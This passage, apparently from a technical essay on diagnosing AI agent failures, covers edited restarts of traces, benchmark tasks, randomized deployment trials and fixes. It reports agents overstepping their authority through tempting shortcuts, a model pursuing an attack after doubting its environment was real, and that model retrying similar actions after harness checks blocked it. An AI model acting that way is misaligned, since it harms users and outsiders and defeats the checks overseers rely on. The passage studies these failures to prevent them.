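Anthropic then inserted sentences into this model's reasoning. The model stopped every time after a statement that the situation was real, and 14% of the time after a neutral sentence. The neutral sentence is a better baseline than no insertion, because interrupting the model's reasoning may change what it does next.

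In another edit, Anthropic told the same model that it could end an impossible task without penalty. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where its assigned target became unavailable, it always ended the task within four turns. It did so within ten turns only 40% of the time when restarted from a later point, after it had considered whether the internet was real. The lack of an acceptable way to stop therefore appears to be one condition behind the attack, and a developer can easily change it.

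### Limits of edited restarts

In Anthropic's longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the results of tool calls. Those results may have been less realistic than the originals, and an agent that notices this could behave differently. A sealed copy of the original environment is better, if the developer can build one.

The edits can also look unnatural. Servers don't normally display a message saying they are not replicas, so a model might react to the message's strangeness as well as its meaning. Testing several wordings, along with a neutral edit of similar length in the same place, helps to separate the two effects.

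Restarting late in a run keeps the agent's earlier actions in the context. Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it was already pursuing the same plan, which would explain why reminders lost their effect so quickly. Restarting earlier keeps fewer of these actions, but the failure usually becomes rarer and the test takes more compute. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) points out that the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the one that most affected the outcome.

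This is especially a problem for settings. If automatic approval was on for 50 commands before the restart, turning it off for the last command tests only a small part of its effect, because the earlier commands may already have led the agent into a dangerous situation. To measure the whole effect, the developer has to change the setting at the start of the run.

A thousand continuations of one trace give a precise picture of a single situation but may reveal little about others. When Anthropic replayed the three incidents with newer models, Claude Opus 5 always declined to take the next step in the transcript from Mythos 5 but almost never declined in the one from the internal research model. Twenty continuations from each of 50 failures, analysed as 50 clusters, would therefore be more informative than 1,000 continuations from one failure. Including successful runs in which the condition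 was true is also important, since a change that helps in known failures might have little effect elsewhere.

The grader can also introduce error. Anthropic used language-model graders and was most confident in comparisons between conditions, which a grader's general strictness affects less. The developer should still hide the edit from the grader where possible, as with any other condition.

### Changing conditions in test environments

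Test environments let a developer change a condition from the start of a run and across many tasks. For *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Cao, Zeng and colleagues built 648 test tasks in seven areas of work. Each task has an acceptable way to finish and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's authority. No attacker tells the agent to take the shortcut. In one scheduling task, a tool's result indicates that a calendar invitation is recommended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent invitations to the participants in one run, although the user had asked only for a poll and its result.

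Across 25,207 trajectories from 13 models, the models that completed the most tasks took shortcuts that exceeded their authority in 43 to 61% of runs. These shortcuts were usually unnecessary, because at least one model completed 86.18% of the tasks without taking one.

While building the tasks, Cao and colleagues ran two models four times each on every task and revised it if fewer than two of the eight runs took a shortcut. Tasks that still didn't qualify went to human reviewers. This process makes the failures common enough to study, so a developer can use the tasks to compare conditions. However, these rates don't show how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use.

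Cao and colleagues changed one condition, the framework around the model. When they used a framework that separates planning from execution, the share of runs in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exceeded its authority fell from 61% to 8%. But the success rate among runs where it stayed within its authority also fell, from 94% to 23%, so much of the apparent improvement came from the agent getting less done. The comparison between models is weaker evidence about causes, because models differ in training and architecture as well as ability.

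A developer could make narrower changes in the same environments, such as including the calendar recommendation in a random half of runs and keeping everything else the same. The developer could also randomize several conditions independently, so that every run provides evidence about all of them and the developer can look for dangerous combinations.

Here too, running new tasks is more informative than repeating the same ones. The three models that exceeded their authority most often did so in about 83 to 86% of their attempts at tasks where it happened at least once.

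### Randomized trials in deployment

An effect seen in a test environment may differ with real users. In a randomized trial, chance decides which real runs get a change, so confounders should be balanced between the groups on average. The developer controls this assignment directly, unlike in a natural experiment with a new default.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed in each group is roughly

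n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the change. To detect a fall in the base failure rate from one in 4,000 to one in 8,000, the developer needs about 188,000 runs per group. They would expect about 47 failures without the change and 24 with it. If they instead restart runs from a dangerous point, they need about 120 restarts per group to detect a fall in the failure rate from 30% to 15%.

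These figures assume independent runs. If the developer assigns the change by user, the number of runs needed roughly doubles even at a correlation of 0.01, the weakest in the earlier example of 100 runs per user. Assigning by user is still sensible when an agent remembers earlier sessions or when a setting that keeps changing would confuse people.

Testing a change that affects only some failures takes even more runs. Suppose the harness requires a listing before any file or folder deletion. Of the 250 failures per million runs, 130 occur in runs that reach such a deletion. Even if the requirement halves those, the total falls only to 185. Detecting that difference by counting all runs would take about 1.6 million of them. If the developer counts only runs that reach a deletion, about 7,200 per group are enough. Deletions occur in 2% of runs, so collecting both groups takes about 720,000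 runs, less than half as many.

Measuring a more common outcome reduces the number of runs needed even further. Agents delete without inspecting in 10% of the runs that reach a deletion, and detecting a halving of that rate takes only about 430 such runs per group. Such a drop would show that the change makes agents inspect more often, but the developer would still need evidence that inspection prevents harm.

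### When a trial is acceptable

A trial exposes people to harm that the developer has reason to expect. It is easiest to justify when one group keeps the current system, the other gets an additional safeguard, and nobody yet knows whether the safeguard is worth the time and effort it takes. Requiring human approval for hundreds of thousands of runs could be such a case. For a safeguard that takes little effort, such as listing a folder, a long trial would mainly delay protection for half the users.

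Removing an effective safeguard at random is much harder to defend. A developer can study the effect of removing it in a sealed environment, where mistakes don't affect anyone's data. The same applies when the agent might harm outsiders, as in Anthropic's incidents, because users who agree to take part can't consent on behalf of a company the agent might attack.

Any harm from the trial should be limited and reversible, for example because the developer keeps backups of everything the agent can delete. Someone needs to review failures as they occur and follow a stopping rule set before the trial begins. Repeatedly checking the results without such a rule makes a false discovery more likely. If the developer already plans to release a safeguard gradually, giving it to users in random order creates a trial without slowing the release.

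### From a condition to a fix

Even after finding the condition that causes a failure, developers still have to decide what to do about it. Huo and colleagues describe two kinds of fix for agents: correcting the run in progress and preventing the same mistake in future runs. In 2011, Parnin and Orso studied whether ranked lists of suspicious code help programmers. Johnson and colleagues cite that study to support the point that finding the relevant line is often not enough to fix a bug.

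Their own study suggests that even causal information helps only modestly. They asked 37 people, mostly students, to work on six bugs, using Holmes for half of them. Participants identified the cause in 86% of cases with Holmes and 80% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.17). With Holmes, participants took longer on five of the six bugs, and their repairs did not clearly improve.

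Participants liked the similar passing tests most, and 20 of the 37 rated them "very useful." Eighteen rated at least one kind of execution trace as not useful. For agents, a comparable report could show an edited and an unedited continuation side by side, starting from the last point they share, with the failure rate for each version. This would give a developer a concrete example to read without presenting one lucky continuation as proof.

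Automated repair systems also test proposed causes by changing them. *DoVer* (2025) turns each hypothesis about a failure into an edit, replays the run and checks whether the agents make more progress. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes individual steps and looks for the smallest repair that makes a failed run succeed. Repairing one trace helps the developer find a fix, but they still have to turn it into a rule that works on other tasks.

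In the experiments on Mythos 5, the model's response to a reminder weakened within three turns, so a warning at the start of a long run would probably do little. A rule that the harness checks right before a dangerous action should be more dependable. For the coding agent, the harness could refuse to delete anything on a shared disk until the agent has listed its contents.

Blocking an action may not prevent a failure if the agent finds another way to cause it. Anthropic estimated that the automatic checks in its coding agent, Claude Code, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. In a small number of restarts after a block, Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was usually blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped its attack after a block. After a new check refuses an action, a developer should let the agent continue to see what it tries next.

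Changing the model's training is another option, but it requires different evidence. Anthropic found no single cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but a version trained on more tasks that reward appropriate behaviour reasoned less selectively in tests, averaging about 2.8 instead of 4.1 on a scale where 1 is best. Anthropic had left some of these tasks out of the final training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and later concluded that leaving them out was a mistake.
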